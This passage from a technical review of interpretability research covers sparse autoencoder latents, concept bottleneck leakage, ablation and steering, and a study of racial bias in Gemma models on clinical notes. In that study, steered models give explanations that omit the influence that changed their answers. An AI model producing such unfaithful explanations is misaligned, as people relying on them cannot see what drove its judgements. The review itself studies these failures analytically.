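Rⱼ = (aⱼ‖vⱼ‖ / ‖x‖) × [cos(vⱼ, t) − y cos(vⱼ, x)]

where vⱼ is the latent's direction, x the image embedding and t the caption embedding. The first term in the brackets is the similarity between the latent and the caption, which researchers often use by itself under the name "logit lens". The second term is there because cosine similarity divides by the length of x, and a latent that points along x makes x longer. Suppose a latent has a similarity of 0.2 with the caption and 0.8 with the image, and the caption's score is 0.3. The bracket is then 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, so the latent lowers the score even though its direction resembles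 the caption.

Dreyer and colleagues checked these estimates by setting the ten most relevant latents to zero, one after another. The score fell further when they ranked latents by estimated contribution than when they ranked them by activation or by the logit lens. In the two largest models, they also found signs that a very active latent can contribute nothing to the score or lower it.

They then found latents for clip art, video game renderings, watermarks and car logos among the strongly active ones that matched no candidate label well. To find errors, they measured how much each latent usually contributes to a class's score on images of that class. They flagged any latent that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual in images of other classes that scored high for that class, and reviewed the flagged latents by hand. They found 76 cases of class names with two meanings,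 such as "crane", 78 cases of compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", 21 cases of writing in the image and 57 spurious correlations.

The images behind these cases tested how well a classifier can tell real members of a class from misleading images. Classifiers based on captions were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings, but they did significantly worse on names with two meanings and on writing. Fuller captions raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.15 for those names and by 0.12 for writing. For spurious correlations the change was −0.005, well within the margin of error.

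A linear classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, including artefacts of the dataset, while a caption embedding is fixed before it is applied to the dataset. This probably explains the result. The test also included 50 artefacts already known to be specific to ImageNet, which favours captions. Caption embeddings can still reflect associations that are common across the web, as zero-shot CLIP's poor results on Waterbirds show.

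A medical example from the same study shows how hard it can be to establish the right label. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink hue, which the researchers describe as a background artefact, and the classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma. When they doubled the red channel of the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell by only about three percentage points, so it would hardly have revealed the problem.

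The experiment shows that the classifier relies on redness. It is less clear that the latents mean "red background", because the edit reddened the lesion as well as the skin around it. The researchers then trained a more robust classifier by adding random amounts of the red direction to the embeddings. This classifier lost only about 5 points on melanomas when they reddened the images, but it treated the main red latent as evidence for melanoma. They consider this valid if the latent reflects the colour of the lesion. Reddening the lesion and the background separately would show whether it does.

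### Latents that miss examples of their concept

A label also suggests that the latent responds whenever the concept is present. Tian and colleagues tested this for language models with a measure they call sensitivity. For each latent, they collected the ten texts that activate it most strongly and five others that also activate it. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the latent.

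Tian and colleagues deliberately left descriptions out of this procedure, because if a latent doesn't activate on texts written from a description, the problem could be either the latent or the description. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They think this is because such descriptions are sometimes too general, which is also a reason to be cautious about automatic labels.

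In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents tested did well. But of 1,347 latents with very high automatic interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were the problem, the researchers showed people texts that had failed to activate a latent, without revealing where they came from. The judges called 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated the latent.

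Wider SAEs were less sensitive, averaging 0.85–0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000. One known cause of missed examples is absorption, where a narrow latent is active in place of a broad one. The averages exclude latents that were rarely active or that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. In the widest SAEs, this removed 79% of latents.

If a latent has low sensitivity, its absence from a list is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the input. But a latent with high sensitivity can still reflect a stereotype. Suppose a "nurse" latent responds only to female nurses. All 15 examples would mention women, the language model would probably write ten more texts about women, and the latent could score 100%. Exposing the problem would require texts about male nurses.

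### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models start from the names. Someone chooses the concepts, and the model predicts the label from its scores for them alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns the input x into concept scores ĉ, and f, called the head, turns the scores into a predicted label ŷ. A linear classifier on SpLiCE's word weights has the same structure. This structure is appealing because a person can read and correct the scores. If the model misses a bird's hooked bill, a user can change that score and get a new prediction.

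This works only if the score for "hooked bill" measures the bill. Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains information about something other than that concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from features visible in a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the model's concepts cover. Training can therefore reward the model for storing signs of spread in the score for the tumour's appearance. If a doctor then corrects that score, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

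Parisini and colleagues measure this with a concepts-task leakage score. For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true value of the concept, ĉᵢ is the model's score for it and y is the true label. H(y) is the label's entropy, or its uncertainty before anything else is known. I is mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty knowing the concept removes. CTL is thus the share of the label's uncertainty that the score removes, minus the share that the true concept would remove.

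Suppose half of the birds in a dataset are waterbirds, and 75% of waterbirds but only 25% of landbirds have a hooked bill. Knowing the true bill shape then removes about 19% of the uncertainty about the label. Now suppose the model scores hooked bills at 0.9 on waterbirds and 0.7 on landbirds, and other bills at 0.3 on waterbirds and 0.1 on landbirds. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies every bill correctly, so concept accuracy is 100% and doesn't reveal that the exact score also identifies every waterbird. The score therefore removes all of the uncertainty about the label, and CTL is 0.81.

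The same thing happened with trained models. On a small synthetic dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted the concepts and the labels with about 99% accuracy. They then gave each model's head the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, and compared its accuracy with that of a head trained on true concepts. One model matched that head, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate because its head had learned to rely on extra information in the predicted concept scores.

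A major cause of leakage is a concept list that leaves out something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from five datasets and trained heads on the true values of the rest:

| Dataset | Accuracy with all concepts | Accuracy with some removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 99.9% | 84.0% |
| Synthetic table (TabularToy) | 100% | 78.6% |
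| Synthetic 2D shapes (dSprites) | 100% | 74.9% |
| Synthetic 3D scenes (3dshapes) | 100% | 65.5% |

The lost accuracy shows how much a model can gain by storing other information in the scores that remain. The researchers trained models on each dataset at three levels of concept supervision, which is the weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the incomplete list produced more leakage. Stronger supervision generally reduced leakage but usually did not prevent it when concepts were missing.

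Using a pretrained model instead of people to label the concepts brings further problems. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CelebA, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Three bottleneck models whose concepts came from CLIP or another image-text model reached F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99, slightly better than the 0.95 of a model trained on human labels. Yet CLIP's concept labels agreed poorly with the human ones, with an average precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65.

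Debole and colleagues measured leakage by predicting gender from the concepts least correlated with it, then adding the others one at a time. If a model's concept scores predict gender better than the true concepts do, the scores contain extra information. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.42 to 0.92 for the three models and 0.41 for the one with human labels, where "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most. On the bird dataset, the three models scored only 0.01 to 0.02, so image-text models do not always cause leakage. But for portraits, concept scores may contain information about gender even when gender is not one of the concepts.

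### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy, and few people will use an inaccurate model. The paper calls leakage benign when the representation holds the information about the label that the named concepts lack, and also keeps each concept's own information in a known place, so that a user can correct the concept without disturbing the rest.

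To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss: the model's error on the label when every concept has its true value. The head then has to make use of corrected concepts. The main test used the bird species dataset with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 extra unnamed values alongside the concept scores, and the other had the concept scores alone:

| | With 500 unnamed values | Named concepts only |
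|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Area under the ROC curve for concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The model with unnamed values also improved when the researcher corrected its concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same in the two heads, compared with 4.5 for two versions of the simpler model trained from different random seeds. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

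This counters the claim that leakage always makes corrections unreliable. A user of such a model can get accurate predictions, correct a concept and expect a sensible response, and see roughly how the model weighs the named concepts. But the named concepts do not fully explain the prediction. Much of the 26-point accuracy gain must come from the unnamed values, and comparing the five largest weights does not show the combined effect of the other several hundred.

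Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, and replies that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list. That seems true of explaining the task, but less true of explaining what the model did. If the head receives only yes-or-no values for the named concepts, the list contains everything the head used, even when the prediction is poor. With 500 unnamed values, the list is no longer complete, and a shortcut such as the background could be among the values it omits. He calls worries about shortcuts legitimate and does not try to rebut them, on the grounds that they apply to neural networks in general. His defence therefore doesn't help someone who wants to use the list to show that a model ignores gender or background.

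### A procedure for labelling a latent

The failures in this section suggest which inputs to examine before trusting a label. The examples in the table are for a latent that someone wants to call "gull":

| Inputs to examine | Example | Result that would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | The 50 images with the highest weights | Many show terns, so "seabird" fits better |
| Middling activations | 50 images near the median weight | Many show white sails |
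| Weak activations | 50 images from the lowest tenth of active images | Most show empty sea |
| Near misses | Pigeons, terns, model gulls | Pigeons activate the latent as strongly as gulls |
| Counterexamples | Gulls in car parks, sea without gulls | The weight drops on land, or stays high without a bird |
| Domain of use | Pictures from the harbour cameras that the model will monitor | The latent misses distant or blurred gulls |

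The first three rows use images in which the latent is active, so they can show that a label is too narrow or wrong, but not what the latent misses. To find what it misses, the auditor needs images chosen for their content, regardless of the latent's activation, as in the last three rows.

Counterexamples are the most important inputs for detecting a spurious correlation, but they are also the hardest to find. Edited pairs can help because the two inputs differ in one attribute and little else. Examples are the same gull pasted onto a beach and a car park, or the same sentence with "he" swapped for "she". Edits can leave traces that the encoder detects, so a few natural counterexamples are still worth finding.

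A latent can behave differently on data unlike its training set, so tests should include inputs from the domain where it will be used. For example, a latent that seems to represent race in general text needs checking on clinical notes before anyone uses it to audit a medical model. The next section covers this case.

As in the swimwear audit, the person who judges the test images should not see the activations, and the auditor should count hits and false alarms separately for each group if the label involves people. Someone other than the judge should write the label. Sample size also limits the conclusion, because a latent that responds to all 50 test images of gulls in car parks could still miss about 6% of such images.

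A label can also include the test results. "Gull: active on 94% of gulls over water and 61% on land, and weakly on white sails" (again with invented numbers) is clumsier than "gull", but it shows that the latent responds partly to the background. If no short description passes the tests, leaving the latent unnamed is safer than using the one that fits best.

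## Testing whether the model uses a component

A latent can have an accurate label and still make no difference to the model's output, because the label only describes which inputs activate the latent. Finding out what the model does with the activation requires changing the latent or the input and measuring the output.

### Ablation, steering and paired edits

Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero. If h is the model's vector at some layer, zⱼ the latent's activation and dⱼ its direction, the edited vector is

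h′ = h − zⱼdⱼ

Steering pushes the vector along the latent's direction by a chosen amount s, whether or not the latent was active:

h′ = h + s·dⱼ

In a paired edit, the researcher runs the unmodified model on two texts or images that differ in one attribute, such as a patient's stated race, and compares the outputs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for interpreting edits inside the model. Ablation suggests that a component is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. The bird classifier from the first section, which subtracts 1.5 times the bamboo weight from the gull weight, shows the difference. For the gull in the bamboo, setting the bamboo weight to zero changes the answer from "landbird" to "waterbird", so the bamboo weight was necessary for the wrong answer. For a gull at sea with a gull weight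 of 0.5, adding a bamboo weight of 0.4 lowers the score to −0.1, which is enough to produce the wrong answer. With a gull weight of 0.9, the same addition would leave the score at 0.3 and the answer would still be right.

A paired edit can test whether a concept in the input is necessary or sufficient for the model's answer. Replacing the bamboo with sea tests whether the answer needed bamboo, and adding bamboo tests whether bamboo is enough to produce it. But the edit can affect the output through any path in the model, so the result doesn't identify which component carried the effect.

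Ablating a single latent often misses a real effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the latents behind a chatbot's assistant persona, gives two reasons. Several latents may carry the same concept, so the others still represent it after one is ablated. The model can also recover the information from another token, where different latents represent it. In the paper's preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it, and the researchers steered in both directions instead.

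The test also has to separate the effect of the edit from that of the SAE's reconstruction error, as in the debiasing experiments described earlier. Both formulas above leave the error in place. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, decode the edited latents and add the original error back, which has the same effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) leaves the error out but compares the ablated reconstruction with an unedited one.

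### Why a predictive latent may have no effect

Researchers usually find candidate latents by correlation, because intervening on every latent takes a lot of compute. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose a vector has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1 and a perfect prediction, but changing the first entry alone doesn't change the output.

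More data of the same kind would not help, because the two entries never differ in it. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this: if an intervention moves the vector in a direction in which the data never vary, no statistic computed from activations and outputs can determine the effect, unless something else restricts how the model could respond. Their alternative uses the model's gradient ∇F, which gives the rate at which the output F changes with each entry of h:

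estimated effect = average of (h′ − h)·∇F(h)

The gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The researchers tested it on four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital. When ablating a single latent changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and a regression on the latent's activation did so in 17–35%. The regression did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token, where many of the latents never fire, and because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

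The choice of latent also changes. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that a correlational method ranked first had almost no effect, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The gradient describes only small changes, and its estimate was badly off for most latents when the researchers pushed them to five times their highest observed activation.

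In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) similarly distinguish latents that detect a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output. Latents that scored well only on detection were relatively poor for steering, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

### A race latent in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used all three tests on one suspicious latent in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2 language model, using existing published SAEs with about 16,000 latents for a middle layer of each.

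To find latents related to race, they ran the models on hospital discharge summaries from adults who had reported their race as Black or white. For each summary, they recorded every latent's highest activation on any token, then trained a sparse linear classifier to predict race from these values. In both models, the most predictive latent's description referred to African-American ethnicity. Its activation alone predicted race with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen Black patient's summary activates the latent more than a randomly chosen white patient's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

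Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race explicitly, which suggests the latent picks up other cues, but the AUROC doesn't prove it. If half the patients were Black and all the mentions of race were in their summaries, a latent that detected only those mentions would reach an AUROC of about 0.54. If one patient in ten were Black, it could reach 0.72.

The tokens that activate the latent are better evidence. In the 2B model it fires on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also fires on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. These examples are the latent's strongest activations, so they do not show how often it responds to such words across all the notes. The 9B model and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each have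 a latent with similar associations.

The published labels for the SAEs came from general text, and several were wrong for clinical notes. A latent labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart valve replacements. One labelled as highway development fired on dialysis and access to blood vessels, apparently because of words like "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace had another language model write new descriptions from clinical examples that did and did not activate each latent. They then tested the descriptions on examples from the top, middle and bottom thirds of each latent's activations. Without the new descriptions, someone searching the labels for medical concepts would have missed the valve latent.

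### Steering the latent

A latent that fires on "incarceration" might only reflect which words occur together in text. To test whether the latent affects the models' judgements about patients, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The prompt told the models to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no, and then explain.

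They steered by raising the activation of the race latent r and decoding the result:

z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α·z_max

h′ = Dz′ + b

Here z_max is the highest activation of any latent for that input, and α sets the strength. They chose α on 100 other summaries, using the share of "yes" answers divided by perplexity, which measures how unnatural the text is. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with latents for white patients.

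| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "yes" answers, Black latent | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Change in share of "yes" answers, white latent | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Outputs that gave the patient's race as Black, Black latent | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Outputs that gave the patient's race as white, white latent | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The effect of the Black latent is very large. An increase of 0.80 means that the model answered "yes" for at least four out of five patients after steering, even though their summaries had not changed.

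None of the explanations mentioned race. In one example, steering changed the race from "not mentioned in the note" to "African American" and the answer from no to yes, and the model justified the answer by the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. Ahsan and Wallace conclude that the written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what determined the answer. The evidence that the explanations omitted an influence is strong, because the answers changed while the notes stayed the same. But the prompt asked for the reasoning after the answer, so the model was justifying a choice it had already made, and reasoning written before the answer might differ. Whether the omitted influence was race depends on what the latent's direction contains.

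### What else the steering may have changed

Suppose the latent's direction is 0.8 parts race and 0.6 parts incarceration, with the two concepts at right angles. Its length is then √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. Suppose also that the model's belligerence score depends only on incarceration:

score = 0 × race + 1 × incarceration

Adding 5 units of the latent raises race by 4 and incarceration by 3. The increase in incarceration raises the score by 3, and race has no effect on the score. The 4 units of race cause another part of the model, which writes the patient's race, to produce "African American". The output would look just like the clinical result, with a newly stated race and a higher assessed risk.

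A linear approximation is often fair near a model's output, even though the model as a whole is not linear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the final step from activations to scores as roughly linear, so a steering direction affects the scores only through the part that projects onto them.

We don't know whether the clinical latent has such a direction. It fires on incarceration, which makes a mixture plausible for the reasons given in the section on correlated concepts. But steering with a latent doesn't always add the same concepts that activate it. The gull latent, for example, responded only to the bird, but steering with it also added sea.

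Confounded steering happens in practice. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another. Researchers build such a vector by subtracting the average activation on failures from the average on successes. In the models studied, nearly all successes were "contradiction" answers and nearly all failures were "entailment" answers, so the vector captured a preference for answering "contradiction". One version of the vector cut accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

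Mueller and colleagues measured side effects more systematically, using sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area they controlled. They trained several kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and steered with the latent that correlated best with each concept. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target concept by the total change in all unrelated concepts. The score averaged 0.25 for a standard ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The total covers seven to nine unrelated concepts, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", so a typical one changed about half as much as the target.

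In correlational tests, most of these same latents predicted only one concept. Checking what activates a latent, even carefully, therefore doesn't guarantee that steering with it will change only one concept. These experiments used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure the effects of steering. They pushed latents to five times their maximum activation, so weaker steering may have smaller side effects.

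The white latents in the clinical study show that steering towards a stated race does not always raise the assessed risk, but they don't rule out this explanation. A white latent presumably adds little related to incarceration, so both explanations predict that it will have little effect. The comparison with the Black latents is also imperfect. Ahsan and Wallace used white latents from later layers because no latent in the middle layers responded only to white people; the candidates also fired on phrases like "white blood cell". In the 9B model, the strength α was 0.9 for the white latent and 0.06 for the Black one.

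The steering formula also replaces h with a reconstruction, without adding the error back. The SAEs were trained on the base Gemma models, but the experiment used the instruction-tuned versions, which could make the error larger. The error is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.80, given how little changed with the white latents, though those were in other layers. A run with α set to zero would show whether it does.

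Other experiments could separate race from incarceration. The table gives the results to expect on the belligerence question if the SAE has merged two concepts that the model keeps apart:

| Experiment | If only race affects the answer | If only incarceration affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with the original latent | More "yes" answers | More "yes" answers |
| Steer with its direction after removing the incarceration part | More "yes" answers | No change |
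| Steer with a clean incarceration direction | No change | More "yes" answers |
| Change only the stated race in the notes | Answers change | No change |

Removing the incarceration part requires a reliable direction for incarceration, which may itself contain some race. Editing the notes avoids that difficulty.

### Notes that differ only in stated race

Ahsan and Wallace made such pairs for other questions. They inserted the patient's race into a summary, changing "y/o M" (year-old male) to "y/o African-American M" in one version and identifying the patient as white in the other. They asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. Any history of arrest or drug use is the same in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between them. Another 100 pairs came from Q-Pain, a set of cases in which every patient should receive pain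 medication. Those pairs also differ in the patient's name, so their results reflect both the name and the stated race.

The outcome was the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", where logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. In the 2B model, this gap was higher for Black patients by 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for gestational hypertension and 0.17 for pain medication. In the 9B model, it was 0.51 higher for fibroids and 0.20 lower for pain medication. All five differences were statistically significant. The smaller model was thus more likely to give pain medication to patients who were Black, while the larger model was less likely to do so.

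These effects are mostly modest. When the model is evenly split between the two answers, a difference of 0.15 raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to about 54%, and a difference of 0.51 raises it to about 62%.

Unlike steering, the paired notes show that stated race changes the models' answers without assuming anything about what a latent's direction contains. The effect may still come from an association with another concept. If the words "African-American" activate the model's internal representation of incarceration, the paired notes will correctly show a difference, because the model is then treating patients differently by race. They will show no difference if the concepts are merged only in the SAE, in which case the steering result was misleading.

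The published pairs do not cover belligerence, so the most striking steering result has not yet been checked this way. The check would need only the same 500 summaries with a stated race inserted. Its result would apply only to stated race, which most real notes do not mention. In those notes, a model could respond to indirect cues, such as a neighbourhood or a diagnosis, that this edit leaves unchanged. Including a version with no stated race would also show whether the model raises its estimate for one group or lowers it for the other.

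### Ablating the race latents

Ahsan and Wallace first tested ablation on a simple writing task. They asked the models to invent a short description of a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race, and generated 500 for each condition. They chose conditions that activate the Black latent strongly. For comparison, they tried adding an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black:

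| Condition and model | No intervention | Latent ablated | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibroids, 9B model | 99% | 73% | 84% |
| Cocaine abuse, 2B model | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B model | 85% | 52% | 71% |

Ablating the latent lowered the share by 34 percentage points on average, while the instruction lowered it by 18. The latent was therefore necessary for part of the over-representation. But the prompt required a race, so a latent that only makes the model more likely to write "African-American" would produce the same result. The task shows that the latent influences which race the model writes, not that race influences a medical judgement. The ablated model also ran on reconstructed activations, which may have contributed to the drop, and ablating random latents would show by how much. In the face-search experiments described earlier, random latents accounted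 for almost all of the apparent reduction in gender bias.

In a harder test, which used the paired notes, the researchers ablated every latent that seemed related to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. This changed the gap between "yes" and "no" by between 0.01% and 2.9%. Ablating race latents in five layers at once did no better.

That percentage can be small even if the bias is gone, because most of a yes–no gap is unrelated to race. The difference between the Black and white versions of a note is a better measure. It fell by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of the original 0.51, and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension, about a sixth. It did not change for the other three tasks. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of the five tasks. It overcorrected on the cocaine question, where the model became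 more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

The paired notes show that the models do use race on these tasks, so the ablation probably failed because the ablated latents carry only a small part of the race information that matters. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks race is dispersed across many latents and entangled with clinical concepts. That would also explain why ablation worked on the invented patients, where the model only had to choose a word for race. They point out that removing the entangled latents would also remove medical information, and that a user would have to work out whether each clinical latent was carrying race.

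### Latents that never respond to their concept

Ablating a latent has no effect if the latent is inactive, and a latent can be inactive even when its direction matches a concept almost perfectly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) calls such latents causally inert. This single-author study from July 2026 mostly concerns a toy model that compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions. The model dropped 10 of the concepts and represented the other 22 well.

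Bal trained two SAEs on the toy model's vectors. One kept 4 latents active per input and recovered the concepts' directions well. He deliberately degraded the other, which kept 13 active even though an average input contained fewer than two concepts. He matched each of the 22 concepts to the latent with the most similar direction, then presented the concept on its own and ablated that latent. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired, compared with 2 (9%) in the good one.

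The 77% is a share of all 22 matches, including some that fell short of the usual standard, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The abstract wrongly describes it as a share of latents that met that standard. When Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter controls on randomness, 18 matches in the degraded SAE met the standard, and 3 of these (17%) were inert. The figure for the good SAE was again 2 of 22 (9%). A fairer summary is therefore that 9% to 17% of close matches were inert, though the samples are very small.

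The inert latents in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999 because the matching used absolute similarity, which ignores sign. The toy model had saved space by placing some pairs of concepts in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each such pair. Because a latent's activations cannot be negative, it fired for only one of the two concepts, but the matching procedure matched it to both.

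Such a latent could still steer the concept that never activated it. Pushing one such latent in the negative direction moved that concept about 310 times as much as it moved other concepts on average, while ablating the latent had no effect. Steering can therefore work with a latent that would be useless for monitoring the concept.

Evidence from a real model is limited. Bal tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2-small, and only 7 had a reasonably matching latent, even with the required similarity lowered to 0.5. One of those 7 latents was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert latents could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. Before running an ablation, a researcher can easily check for this problem by counting how often the latent fires on inputs that contain the concept. If it never does, that would explain a null result.

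### Necessity and the choice of SAE

Latents that respond to a single word make necessity simple to test, because it is clear which output they should affect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) studied these latents in six language models with three SAE families. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the logit of its word. In 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated other latents of similar strength.

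A statistically significant drop in the word's logit can still be small. In the Gemma models for which Cho and colleagues compare early and late layers, the average drop ranged from 0.006 to 0.07 in the first quarter of the layers and from 0.04 to 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 lowers the odds of the word by about 23%, and a drop of 0.006 lowers them by less than 1%. Ablations in early layers disturbed later layers more, so the change in the word's own logit doesn't capture their whole effect.

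The results also depended on the SAE. Cho and colleagues ranked all words by their predicted scores at the ablated layer, and checked whether the latent's word stayed within twice its original rank. It did for 96–98% of latents with the LlamaScope family, compared with 62–71% with the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2. They interpret a high percentage as redundancy, with other latents making up for the missing one, though an ablation that removes very little would also produce a high percentage.

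LlamaScope and GemmaScope decompose different language models, so the difference in models could explain that contrast. But the figure also varied between SAE families on a single model, Gemma-3-1B, where it was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK. Ahsan and Wallace's race latents come from GemmaScope, and an SAE trained differently on the same layers might concentrate race in fewer latents or spread it over more. Their ablation result is therefore evidence about those particular latents, and anyone using a different SAE would have to rerun the test.

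## Removing an unwanted association by editing components

Ablating race latents hardly changed the clinical judgements in the previous section, but similar edits have worked on simpler tasks. To be worth using, these edits have to improve on easier remedies, such as deleting a few words from the training text or balancing the data.

### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), an influential early method for cases where a spurious attribute perfectly predicts the training labels. These cases are especially hard because no training example shows whether the classifier should use that attribute or the intended one.

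The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. A linear classifier read the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while the test set contained all four combinations of gender and profession in equal numbers.

SHIFT first estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy and keeps the influential ones, 67 in this case. A person then looks at the texts that most activate each latent and the words it makes more likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant and set them to zero, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

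| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
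| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns imply that the original classifier was right on about 99% of biographies that fit the training pattern and about 25% of those that break it, so it was mostly recognising gender. After SHIFT, these accuracies are about 93% and 85%. If a is the first accuracy and b the second, accuracy on profession is (a + b)/2 and agreement with gender is (a + 1 − b)/2, which can be solved for a and b.

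Retraining helped even though the data were as biased as before. The ablation had presumably removed the easiest clues to gender, which left profession as the better way to separate the two classes.

Choosing 55 latents with the help of the balanced labels, instead of relying on the person's judgement, gave the same average accuracy but a lower worst-group accuracy. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used the model's own neurons, because they could interpret almost none of those neurons.

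Finding the influential latents takes a lot of computation in large models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace this search with a sparse regression on recorded activations. They report comparable performance with much less computation on a task where the classifier has to generalise to new data. But a regression can't separate two attributes that always occur together, so a person still has to judge the latents it finds.

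### Whether the biographies need an SAE

Critics object that success on this task doesn't show that SAEs are useful, because the task is too easy. A biography of a woman is full of "she" and "her", so latents that respond to single words may be enough to solve it.

Other researchers tested this by dividing the 55 latents into two sets. Ten come from the SAE directly after the embedding layer, where each token has a vector but the model has not yet combined information from different words. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% accuracy in the worst group, close to the result for all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

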